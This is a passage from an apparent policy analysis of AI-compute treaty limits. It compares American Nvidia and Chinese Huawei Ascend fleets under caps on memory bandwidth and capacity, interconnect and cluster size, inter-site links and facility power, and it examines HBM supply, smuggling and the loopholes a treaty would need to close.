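Large-batch training is usually well above the balance, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Decode, the stage that generates text, is well below it. For a single user, the chip performs two operations for each two-byte parameter it reads, or one operation per byte, so a B200 can use at most 1/281 of its peak. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar range of one to two operations per byte. Prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, is closer to training. For the Chinese model Qwen3, *FengHuang*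 (2025) reports that decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

Serving more users with each read of the parameters raises the arithmetic intensity of decode. For a dense model, arithmetic and memory bandwidth become equally limiting at about 281 simultaneous users on a B200 and 235 on a 910C. *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, found in simulations that its decode chip was slower than an H100 at a batch size of 256, where arithmetic matters more. Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-R1 uses about one in 18, so it would need roughly 5,100 users on B200s and 4,300 on 910Cs.

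Batching does not help with cached context. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token and reads them back. Each user has a separate cache, so users can't share the reading. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the minimum time for a decode step:

minimum time = (bytes of parameters + bytes of cached context) ÷ peak memory bandwidth

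A typical model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB and might cache 131 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, one user's cache is 13 GB, and generating each new token takes at least 3.6 milliseconds on a B200 and 9.1 milliseconds on a 910C. A chip serving ten such users at once could read the parameters once for all of them, but it would still have to read 131 GB of cache.

### Reinforcement learning

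Reinforcement learning uses a lot of decode because the model has to generate its attempts. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so if the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of total operations, though its share of the time can be much larger.

Suppose a dense model generates 16 attempts at once and trains at 40 per cent utilisation. Generation performs 16 operations per byte read from memory, so a B200 can use at most 5.7 per cent of its peak compute during generation, which takes 70 per cent of the total time. With 128 attempts at once, generation's share of the time falls to 23 per cent. Long attempts make large batches difficult because their caches fill the memory.

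In the 16-attempt case, the Ascend fleet would finish about 11 per cent sooner than the Nvidia fleet because it has more bandwidth. If the Ascend fleet's utilisation in training were 30 per cent instead of 40, the two would finish at almost the same time. A cap on peak FLOP/s would not account for this advantage. It would also encourage developers who rely on reinforcement learning to buy chips with more bandwidth for the same arithmetic, such as the Ascend 950DT, whose ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is only 106 operations per byte.

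### The reference fleets under a memory cap

In the table, each cap equals the Nvidia fleet's total, so the United States keeps all its B200s and their 225 exaFLOP/s.

| Capped quantity | Nvidia fleet | Ascend fleet | 910Cs China could keep | Their 16-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit throughput | 225 exaFLOP/s | 226 exaFLOP/s | 299,000 | 225 |
| Memory bandwidth | 800 PB/s | 960 PB/s | 250,000 | 188 |
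| Memory capacity | 19.2 PB | 38.4 PB | 150,000 | 113 |

A capacity cap is harder on China partly because the 910C's memory is slow for its size. A B200 can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds, while a 910C takes 40. The Ascend fleet can read only 23 of its 38.4 petabytes in 24 milliseconds. A capacity cap would count the other 15 petabytes in full, although they contribute little when users want fast responses.

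A bandwidth cap would be fairer for inference limited by memory bandwidth, since fleets with equal bandwidth can read the same amount of data per second. The measurements only partly support this. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, the 910C decoded at about 90 per cent of the H100's speed, which is closer to its share of the H100's bandwidth (97 per cent) than of its peak arithmetic (76 per cent). But it did about as well in prefill, which depends on arithmetic, so software may explain much of the result. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, Blackwell's lead over the H100 was far larger than its 2.4-fold advantage in bandwidth. For large-batch training, a bandwidth cap would be unfair to China, which would lose a sixth of its arithmetic.

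Bandwidth is also likely to be a more stable metric than capacity for comparing rival states' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's in 2026 and will provide about 9 times as much in 2028. An equal capacity cap would therefore favour the United States more each year. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of the compute gap by its estimates of the bandwidth gap suggests that the American advantage in computing power per unit of bandwidth will grow much less, from about 2.8 times in 2026 to 3.1 times in 2028.

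### What a capacity limit catches

Limiting a cluster's memory capacity restricts the size of the model it can train. Training needs far more memory than inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's more precise copy and running averages. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, would need 10.7 terabytes, the memory of 56 B200s or 84 910Cs. The 1,280 GB trigger in the draft by Scher and colleagues corresponds to a model with about 80 billion parameters.

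A national limit would not restrict model size in this way, but it would restrict how many copies of a model the country could train or run at once. The Nvidia fleet could hold about 1,800 copies of that 671-billion-parameter model, each with everything needed for training.

Capacity limits can also restrict distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over several sites. If the links between sites are slow, each site usually trains a full copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. A limit of 5 terabytes per site would be too small to train a full copy of the 671-billion-parameter model. The developer would have to split the model across sites despite the slow links, use a smaller model or find a way to save memory.

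### What a bandwidth limit catches

A bandwidth limit mainly restricts fast inference and long contexts. A B200 takes 4.6 milliseconds to read the 37 GB of parameters that DeepSeek-R1 needs for each token, while a 910C takes 12 milliseconds. An operator can respond faster by spreading the parameters over more chips and reading them in parallel, but this uses more of the bandwidth allowance.

The limit would have less effect on bulk work, such as producing synthetic data overnight, where nobody needs a quick answer and the operator can use very large batches. It would have almost no effect on the main matrix multiplications in training. A state could therefore use bandwidth as the unit for limiting how quickly AI systems work through long tasks, but would need another unit to prevent large training runs.

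American export rules already include a memory-bandwidth threshold of 6,500 GB/s. A cap on arithmetic alone can miss inference capacity, as with Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with reduced arithmetic performance but fast memory.

### China's supply of high-bandwidth memory

China's shortage of HBM complicates the question of fairness. Huawei needs more memory than Nvidia for the same peak arithmetic, but it can obtain far less. Epoch AI estimates that its 1.5 million chips in 2026 consist of:

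- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with memory that is probably not HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. Huawei uses its own brand names for the 950 series' memory, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but Epoch AI expects the domestic HBM to come from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC. CXMT's current abilities may explain why the 950DT now has 96 GB instead of the promised 144. Both versions have four stacks, and Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version has eight memory dies per stack instead of twelve.

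The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), as little as 20 per cent of the output is usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent, compared with around 70 per cent at the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's rate, it could make two to three and a half times as much usable HBM3E from the same wafers.

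ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with still more memory, 288 GB, and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s. The capacity matches Xu's 2025 roadmap speech, which gave 4,460 terabytes for a system of 15,488 Ascend 960s, or 288 GB each. Some versions may have a different capacity, since *Ascend 910*, a reference page on Huawei's chips, lists up to 1 petabyte for a newer 4,096-chip system, or about 244 GB each. The bandwidth is less certain, because Xu promised twice that of the 950, which would be 8 TB/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 9.6 TB/s and notes that Huawei did not confirm which memory the chip would use.

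The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs contain about 23 petabytes of Chinese-made HBM, enough for only 80,000 Ascend 960DTs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026, or about 1,700 petabytes. If each country had a ceiling of 200 petabytes, Nvidia's supply would reach it in about six weeks, while Huawei's domestic supply would take more than eight years at the 2026 rate. Huawei's domestic supply is rising quickly, though, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much by 2028. American negotiators could still object that the ceiling would stop their side almost at once while China kept building, and Chinese negotiators could reply that each gigabyte gives the United States more computing power.

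The shortage also gives the two sides something to trade. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls. The United States could offer to relax them in return for a verified ceiling on Chinese memory.

### Counting stacks

HBM is practical to limit by treaty, partly because only a few companies make it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply Nvidia, while CXMT and XMC are the main Chinese producers. Their shipping records could provide a check on the declared number of accelerators. HBM stacks are also separate components that an inspector can count in an opened sample accelerator.

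The treaty should count gigabytes rather than memory stacks, because stacks differ in size. The B200 has eight stacks of 24 GB, and the 910C has eight of 16 GB. The Ascend fleet has three times as many stacks as the Nvidia fleet but only twice the capacity.

HBM stacks are easy to stockpile. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. At 16 GB each, that is 112 petabytes, enough for almost three Ascend reference fleets. A treaty that gave similar notice would encourage the same stockpiling, so the parties should declare their stocks as of a date before the announcement.

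Patel and colleagues also describe intermediaries smuggling HBM into China attached to non-functional chips. A count of working accelerators would miss this memory. The treaty would have to count loose stacks and stacks in any package, whether or not the processor works.

### Substitutes for HBM

Ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and computers, is already a substitute for HBM. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, a cap on HBM alone would miss all 750,000 of these chips, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 319 exaFLOP/s, more than either reference fleet. Their low bandwidth matters less in prefill, so Huawei can use these chips there and keep its scarce HBM for decode. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference or for leading models that use modern reinforcement learning. The treaty could avoid disputes over what counts as HBM by covering all memory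 attached to an accelerator.

That definition would still leave out memory on the processor die. On-chip memory is much faster than HBM but takes up silicon area, so most chips have little of it. Cerebras's wafer-sized processors rely on it and would need a separate rule, because they would count for almost nothing under a cap on attached memory but would have enormous totals under a bandwidth cap that included on-chip memory.

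Developers can also reduce the memory a model needs. At 4 bits per parameter instead of 8, DeepSeek-R1 would shrink from 671 GB to about 336 GB and would fit on two B200s instead of four, or three 910Cs instead of six, before counting cached context. The 910C has no 4-bit arithmetic, but it can store parameters in 4 bits and convert them before multiplying. Both countries could therefore fit larger models under an existing capacity limit.

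Another option is to keep part of the model in a server's main memory or in storage and fetch it when needed. *HyPAIC* (2026), for example, proposes a personal computer that runs trillion-parameter models using high-bandwidth flash, a faster form of the memory in solid-state drives.

Offloading works much better for training than for fast inference. Suppose a 910C trains a dense model on 10,000 tokens at a time at 40 per cent of its peak. It performs 60,000 operations per parameter, while about 6 bytes per parameter cross the link to the server: the 2-byte parameter twice and its 2-byte correction once. The link then has to carry about 30 GB a second, below the 64 GB a second that Blablová and Rahman give for the common PCIe 4.0 connection. Fetching DeepSeek-R1's 37 GB over the same connection would take more than half a second for each generated token. Developers could therefore use offloading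 to train a model larger than a capacity limit on accelerator memory was meant to allow, but not to get around a bandwidth limit on fast inference.

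## Limit interconnect bandwidth and the size of linked clusters

A treaty could let each side keep its chips but limit how they are linked. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave much of their computing capacity unused. A limit on bandwidth per chip would restrict Nvidia hardware most, while a limit on the number of chips in a fast-linked group would restrict Huawei hardware most. A limit on bandwidth between sites would treat the two alike, but some newer training methods need very little communication between sites.

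### How developers divide a training run

Developers combine four ways of dividing the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different training examples. The groups average their corrections after every step.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer. The chips have to combine partial results several times per layer before they can continue.
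- **Expert parallelism** puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In every layer with experts, each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back.

Tensor parallelism needs much faster links than pipeline parallelism. Suppose eight B200s split each layer of a large dense model between them. If the layers are 16,384 numbers wide and the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak, each chip has to send about 85 GB a second to keep up with its arithmetic. If the same eight chips handle eight layers and pass the results to the next group, they send those results at only about 1.5 GB a second in total.

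Links between ordinary servers typically carry about 25 GB a second, according to Zuo and colleagues, and those in DeepSeek's clusters carry 50. These speeds are plenty for pipeline parallelism but too low for tensor parallelism, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server. *LLM training*, a page of technical notes, describes a typical Nvidia setup with tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers and data parallelism across a thousand. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* cites a 43 per cent performance loss when a training job runs over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, instead of Nvidia's faster NVLink.

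### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's supernodes

The chips that share the fastest links form a scale-up domain. Nvidia's domains used to be single servers with eight chips, but its current racks put 72 chips on one NVLink network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 48 eight-chip servers through a network called the Unified Bus. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between servers than inside them. A separate, slower network connects one CloudMatrix 384 to another.

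Huawei has since announced much larger domains. The Ascend 950 system that TechNode describes has 1,024 chips, while Xu promised in a 2025 roadmap speech one system with 8,192 Ascend 950s and another with 15,488 Ascend 960s. The table's link figures count both directions, although Huawei's roadmap doesn't make this explicit for its future systems. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's current product page, while an earlier Nvidia brief gave 260 TB/s for the rack, or 3.6 TB/s per chip.

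| System | Chips per domain | Link bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Total link bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak 8-bit throughput (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 1.8 | 130 | 360 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3.0 | 216 | 1,260 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.78 | 301 | 577 (INT8) |
| Ascend 950 system | 1,024 | 1.7 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Atlas 950 (roadmap) | 8,192 | 2.0 | 16,400 | 8,000 |
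| Atlas 960 (roadmap) | 15,488 | 2.2 | 34,000 | 30,000 |

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 exaFLOP/s for the 15,488-chip Atlas clusters, which use optical networking. That is 7.7 petaFLOP/s per chip and twice the 4-bit total in Xu's speech. Huawei may have made the chip faster, or the new figure may include sparse operations.

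A Rubin rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 have almost the same peak 16-bit performance, 288 and 289 petaFLOP/s, although the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips.

A treaty would have to specify whether bandwidth is counted in one direction or both. Zuo and colleagues give all their figures for one direction, while Nvidia's usual figures count both. The 910C's links carry 392 GB/s in one direction, or 784 GB/s in both. Comparing the lower number with Nvidia's 1,800 GB/s would make a B200's links look 4.6 times as fast as a 910C's, when they are 2.3 times as fast.

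### A ceiling on bandwidth per chip

The United States set a ceiling of this kind, 600 GB/s, in its 2022 export rules, and Nvidia met it with chips such as the A800 and H800. Suppose a treaty set the ceiling at 0.8 TB/s in both directions, just above the 910C's bandwidth. The Ascend fleet could keep its full link bandwidth of 235 petabytes a second. The Nvidia fleet's total would fall from 180 to 80 petabytes a second, about a third of the Ascend fleet's, although the two fleets have the same peak arithmetic.

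A faster chip also needs faster links, because it finishes its share of the work sooner. Splitting the layers of the example model over 64 B200s requires about 770 GB a second in each direction, which NVLink can just supply but the ceiling would forbid. The same split over 64 910Cs requires about 260 GB a second, well within their limit. The ceiling would more than halve the Ascend 950DT's bandwidth too, but that chip does less than a fifth of a B200's 16-bit arithmetic and could tolerate the cut better.

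American developers could still train large models under this ceiling. An eight-way split needs only 85 GB a second in each direction, so they would mainly lose the ability to spread a single layer over many chips. Nvidia could restore some of that ability by putting more dies in each package, since links between dies in a package wouldn't count toward the ceiling.

A cap on a country's total link bandwidth would instead favour the side with Nvidia chips, because Huawei's chips have 30 per cent more link bandwidth per unit of 16-bit arithmetic. If both countries had to stay within the Nvidia fleet's 180 petabytes a second, China could keep about 230,000 of its 300,000 Ascend chips, with a peak of 173 exaFLOP/s.

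### A ceiling on the size of a domain

A limit of 72 chips per domain would allow Nvidia's racks but require splitting each Huawei CloudMatrix 384 into at least six domains. At 16-bit precision, 72 Ascend 910Cs have a peak throughput of 54 petaFLOP/s, a third of the 162 petaFLOP/s for 72 B200s. Raising the limit to 384 chips would allow Huawei's current system but would also let Nvidia build domains with three times that system's throughput.

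Limiting the throughput of each domain would be fairer than limiting its number of chips. A limit of 300 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision would allow one CloudMatrix 384 or one Rubin rack. But it would rule out the larger Atlas systems, which Huawei depends on to make up for its slower chips.

The effect on training would be modest, because developers can connect many small domains over the slower network. For example, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the open-source project Marin, with 535 billion parameters, that was due to train for about three months. The run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks and takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Those figures imply a utilisation of about 19 per cent, similar to other published runs of large mixture-of-experts models. A 72-chip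 limit would allow this run, although the run is almost three times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training.

Developers are also learning to train on machines with less suitable networks. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers. People had considered this unfeasible, partly because of interconnect bottlenecks.

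Domain size matters more for inference, but mainly when users want fast answers. Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 of the 910C chips in a CloudMatrix 384, with one expert on each die, and each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second. DeepSeek spread the same model over 18 ordinary eight-chip servers and averaged 1,850 tokens a second from each Nvidia H800, which has about the same memory bandwidth as a 910C. The smaller domains seem to have reduced DeepSeek's output only slightly. But SemiAnalysis found that at a faster response speed, a Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack produced more than four times as many tokens as one in an eight-chip server.

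A domain limit would be quick to reverse. The chips in a divided supernode would still have all their ports, so a government that left the treaty would only need to reconnect cables and switches. Inspectors could reduce the risk by removing the switches. The CloudMatrix 384 joins its servers through 112 switch chips in its four communication racks, and without them the system would fall back to domains of eight accelerators.

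### The 25 Gbit/s test

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses link speed to define a cluster but does not limit the speed itself. Chips count as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits a second (about 3 GB a second), if they are in the same place, or if they work together on a job.

The draft lists Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack and the CloudMatrix 384 as examples of clusters that governments would have to bring into declared facilities. Both are far above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A single B200 can send data at 7,200 gigabits a second. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would also be covered, even if no cable connected them.

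Because chips in the same building already count together, the 25 Gbit/s test matters mainly for separate sites. Scher and colleagues chose a speed faster than internet connections outside data centres so that the rule wouldn't catch ordinary people. They also wanted the threshold low enough to hinder developers who split a run among several small, undeclared clusters. The rule about working together also covers slower links, but inspectors would then have to show that the sites had shared a job.

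### Training over slow links

With enough fibre, training across distant sites loses little throughput. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of single-site throughput. Google trained its Gemini model across several sites, as *multicluster training* notes. The practice is spreading because, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026), the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link of 136 terabits a second between two sites 83 kilometres apart, more than 5,000 times the draft's threshold.

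A method called DiLoCo makes much slower links usable. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change in its parameters. A central program averages the changes, applies them to a shared model and returns the result. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times to avoid peaks in traffic, and compresses each value to 4 bits.

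Google's latest version also lets sites continue without waiting for each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, dividing the work among eight groups of chips that exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training, and its training needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also matched conventional training on a 9-billion-parameter model with fewer tokens.

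These results don't yet reach the scale a treaty would regulate. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, a thirtieth of the draft's ban threshold and about a ninetieth of Marin's run. Model quality at 10^25 or 10^26 operations is unknown, although Douillard and colleagues found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

Reliability gives developers another reason to train on independent groups of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight independent groups spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training. The groups can also use different hardware. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips without losing quality, even though the slowest group was 18 per cent behind the fastest and they then added further delays. If the method also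 works across manufacturers, China could combine its Nvidia and Ascend chips in one training run.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated how poor a link could be and still support training. On a tiny network with 22,000 parameters, 5 bits per value were enough, and missing 10 per cent of the exchanges raised the final error by only about 2.4 per cent. A small language model tolerated 1 bit per value early in training, but Reddy didn't test how much precision it needs later. But corrupting even one in a million of the bits that hold the scaling factors ended a run, so the link has to deliver those bits exactly.

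### A limit on bandwidth between sites

How much a bandwidth limit between sites would restrict training depends on the size of the sites. The table compares two pairs of sites at 40 per cent utilisation. In one pair, each site has half of a reference fleet and trains a mixture-of-experts model as sparse as DeepSeek-R1 on 60 million tokens per step. In the other, each site has six B200s, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, and trains a dense model on a million tokens per step.

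| Bandwidth needed in each direction (Gbit/s) | 16-bit exchange every step | 4-bit exchange every 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half a reference fleet at each site | 36,000 | 380 |
| Six B200s at each site | 14 | 0.15 |

The large sites need the same bandwidth between them whether they use B200s or 910Cs, because the fleets have equal peak throughput. This makes a limit on bandwidth between sites the fairest of the interconnect limits. It would also restrict large sites for now. At 25 gigabits a second, they could exchange updates only about every 360 steps, 15 times less often than in Google's tests, and would probably produce a worse model.

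Such a limit would be hard to check. Reddy estimates that one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometre fibre can carry 158 billion 5-bit values a second, or roughly 800 gigabits. A single wavelength could therefore meet the large sites' needs under DiLoCo, and a fibre can carry dozens of them alongside ordinary traffic.

The 25 Gbit/s threshold is far too high to obstruct small hidden sites. Two sites with six B200s each could exchange full corrections after every step without reaching it, and with DiLoCo they would need only a good home internet connection. Twenty-four such sites, with 144 chips in total, could perform the banned 10^24 operations in about three months. That is three times as many groups as in Google's main tests, so the resulting model might be worse, but the links would not prevent the attempt.

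Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a limit of 0.1 gigabits a second would cover ordinary households and offices. A better draft would count all the chips under one owner's control as one cluster, wherever they are and however slowly they communicate. A developer could still conceal a cluster by dividing its chips among several owners, so governments would also need records of sales as small as six chips.

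## Limit facility power

A developer can hide slow data links among ordinary internet traffic, but nobody can run thousands of chips without a large supply of electricity. A treaty could therefore cap power, in megawatts (MW), and inspectors could read the total from a meter without opening a server. But the Ascend fleet needs more than twice as much power as the Nvidia fleet for the same peak throughput, so equal caps would leave China with less than half the American peak throughput.

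### Five measures of a site's power

A treaty could count power at any of five points, and the results vary widely. The table applies all five to the Ascend fleet, as if all 300,000 chips were at one site.

| Quantity | What it covers | Ascend fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | The maker's power rating for each chip, added up | 210 MW |
| Metered IT load | The draw of all computing equipment, including host processors, storage and switches | up to 469 MW |
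| Total facility draw | IT load plus cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply | up to 609 MW |
| Grid connection capacity | The most the site may take from the public grid | 700 MW |
| Annual energy | Total facility draw added up over a year | 3,200 gigawatt-hours |

The connection capacity is an invented figure that leaves the owner some room to expand. The annual energy figure is based on an assumed average draw of 60 per cent of the maximum, the share used in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which compares data centre costs in the two countries.

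Power is a rate, like FLOP/s, and energy is a total, like FLOP. A cap on annual energy would therefore work like a cap on annual operations. Under an energy cap, an owner could run every chip at full speed for six months and switch them off for the other six.

Data centre operators express the overhead for cooling and other services as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total facility draw ÷ metered IT load

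*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, assumes a default PUE of 1.15 for sites with B200s and 1.30 for Chinese sites with Nvidia's H800. If these values are about right, a Chinese operator needs 13 per cent more facility power than an American one to run the same equipment. A cap on total facility power would count that extra power against China, even though the extra power adds no computing capacity. ChinaTalk uses a PUE of 1.11 for both countries and reports company averages between 1.08 (Meta) and 1.18 (Microsoft).

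### The power the two fleets need

The 100,000 B200s have a total rated chip power of 100 MW, at 1,000 watts each. The 300,000 Ascend 910Cs total 210 MW, at 700 watts each.

The 700-watt figure needs checking because two columns in Blablová and Rahman's specification table are inconsistent. The table lists the 910C at 752 teraFLOP/s and 700 watts, which is 1.07 teraFLOP/s per watt, but its efficiency column gives 1.14. Either the chip draws only about 660 watts or Blablová and Rahman calculated the efficiency from a higher throughput. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910C*, an online specification page, supports the second explanation. It reports the maker's claims of 700 watts and 800 teraFLOP/s, which give 1.14. This support is weak because the page names no author, and the evidence from *Ascend to Science* still favours a peak close to 752 teraFLOP/s. Even at 660 watts, the Ascend fleet would need 198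 MW, about twice as much as the Nvidia fleet.

The gap is wider for complete systems. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, from Tom's Hardware, reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates of 559 kW for Huawei's 384-chip supernode and 145 kW for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. The current text of the SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), puts the supernode at 4.1 times the rack's power, or about 595 kW. At the 599.8 kW that ChinaTalk uses, the Ascend fleet would draw 469 MW and Blackwell racks with the same peak throughput would draw 181 MW, which raises the ratio from 2.1 to 2.6.

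The accelerators account for less than half of the supernode's power. Much of the rest goes to host processors, switches and the 6,912 optical transceivers that link the chips. A treaty that counted only rated chip power would leave out this equipment. That would help China, because Huawei relies on networking to make up for slower chips.

Huawei's newer systems have lower peak throughput per watt of system power than their predecessor, as the table shows. The power figures for the last two rows come from Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* and *Atlas 800 AI Server*.

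| System | Power (kW) | 16-bit (teraFLOP/s per watt) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack, 72 chips | 145 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 4.97 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 600 | 0.48 | 0.96 (INT8) | none |
| Atlas 950 cabinet, 64 Ascend 950DTs | about 100 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Atlas 650E server, 8 Ascend 950DTs | about 14.5 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Huawei doesn't specify whether its power figures are maximums or typical loads, so the last two rows may understate efficiency in normal use. But the cabinet's figure leaves out the separate communication cabinets that, according to *Ascend 910*, the largest version of the system needs.

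Even Huawei's server with the original Ascend 910 delivered more 16-bit computation per watt than the new air-cooled server. CMC's *Atlas 800 Training Server* (2021) lists a maximum power of 5.6 kilowatts for that older server. With eight chips at 256 teraFLOP/s each, that is 0.37 teraFLOP/s per watt. Huawei has since added faster memory and links and 4-bit arithmetic, none of which raises the 16-bit rate.

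### An equal 100 MW for each side

Suppose a treaty allowed each country 100 MW. The next table shows what each country would get at three of the five measuring points, with annual operations calculated at 40 per cent utilisation. The first row uses the ratings of individual chips, and the other two use complete systems. The third row also assumes the PUE values from *Token Arena*.

| What the 100 MW covers | Nvidia peak (exaFLOP/s) | Ascend peak (exaFLOP/s) | Nvidia operations per year | Ascend operations per year |
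|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated chip power | 225 | 107 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Metered IT load | 124 | 48 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.1 × 10^26 |
| Total facility draw | 108 | 37 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^26 |

The American lead grows from 2.1 to 2.9 times when power is measured for the whole building instead of the chip. Under a cap on the building's total power draw, the United States could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about nine months, while China would need more than two years.

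Peak throughput exaggerates the gap between American and Chinese hardware for work limited by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk compared two 400 MW data centres, one with 2,154 Blackwell racks and the other with 520 of Huawei's supernodes. It assumed that training performs 200 operations for each byte read from memory, too few to keep either chip's arithmetic circuits fully busy. It then estimated that the American site performs 248 exaFLOP/s and the Chinese one 128, a ratio of 1.9. The gap is smaller than at peak throughput because Huawei's 910C has more memory bandwidth relative to its peak throughput than Blackwell does.

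### Correcting for efficiency

China could reasonably ask for a larger allowance, because it would need 258 MW of IT load to match the 124 exaFLOP/s that the United States gets from 100 MW.

China could use the extra power allowance for Nvidia chips, as it could with a higher ceiling on throughput or die area. ChinaTalk estimates that an eight-chip H200 server draws 10.6 kW, including its share of the network's power. If China filled its 258 MW with these servers, their peak throughput would be 193 exaFLOP/s, well above the American total. The correction would therefore have to apply to chip models instead of countries. Inspectors would then need to know which chips were in each building, which they could not learn from a power meter.

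The treaty would also need an agreed efficiency for every model, which makes the power measurement redundant:

corrected capacity = power × (peak throughput ÷ power) = peak throughput

Negotiators who chose power to avoid disputes over chip ratings would face those disputes again, and they would also have to agree on how much power each system draws.

New chips would make the agreed efficiencies obsolete. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that early samples of Nvidia's Rubin rack, running DeepSeek-R1, delivered 5.4 times as much inference per megawatt as the Blackwell rack. The United States could replace its racks and do far more inference with the same power. If the correction stayed the same, China's 258 MW would no longer bring it close to parity.

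A revision based on 16-bit peak throughput would make matters worse. At its reported 2,300 watts, a Rubin chip performs 1.74 teraFLOP/s per watt at 16 bits, compared with 2.25 for the B200. Rubin would therefore count as 23 per cent less efficient, and the formula would allow the American side more power. Most of Rubin's gains are in low-precision arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so the parties would have to agree on a number format and a workload before settling on a correction.

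### Who a power cap would restrict

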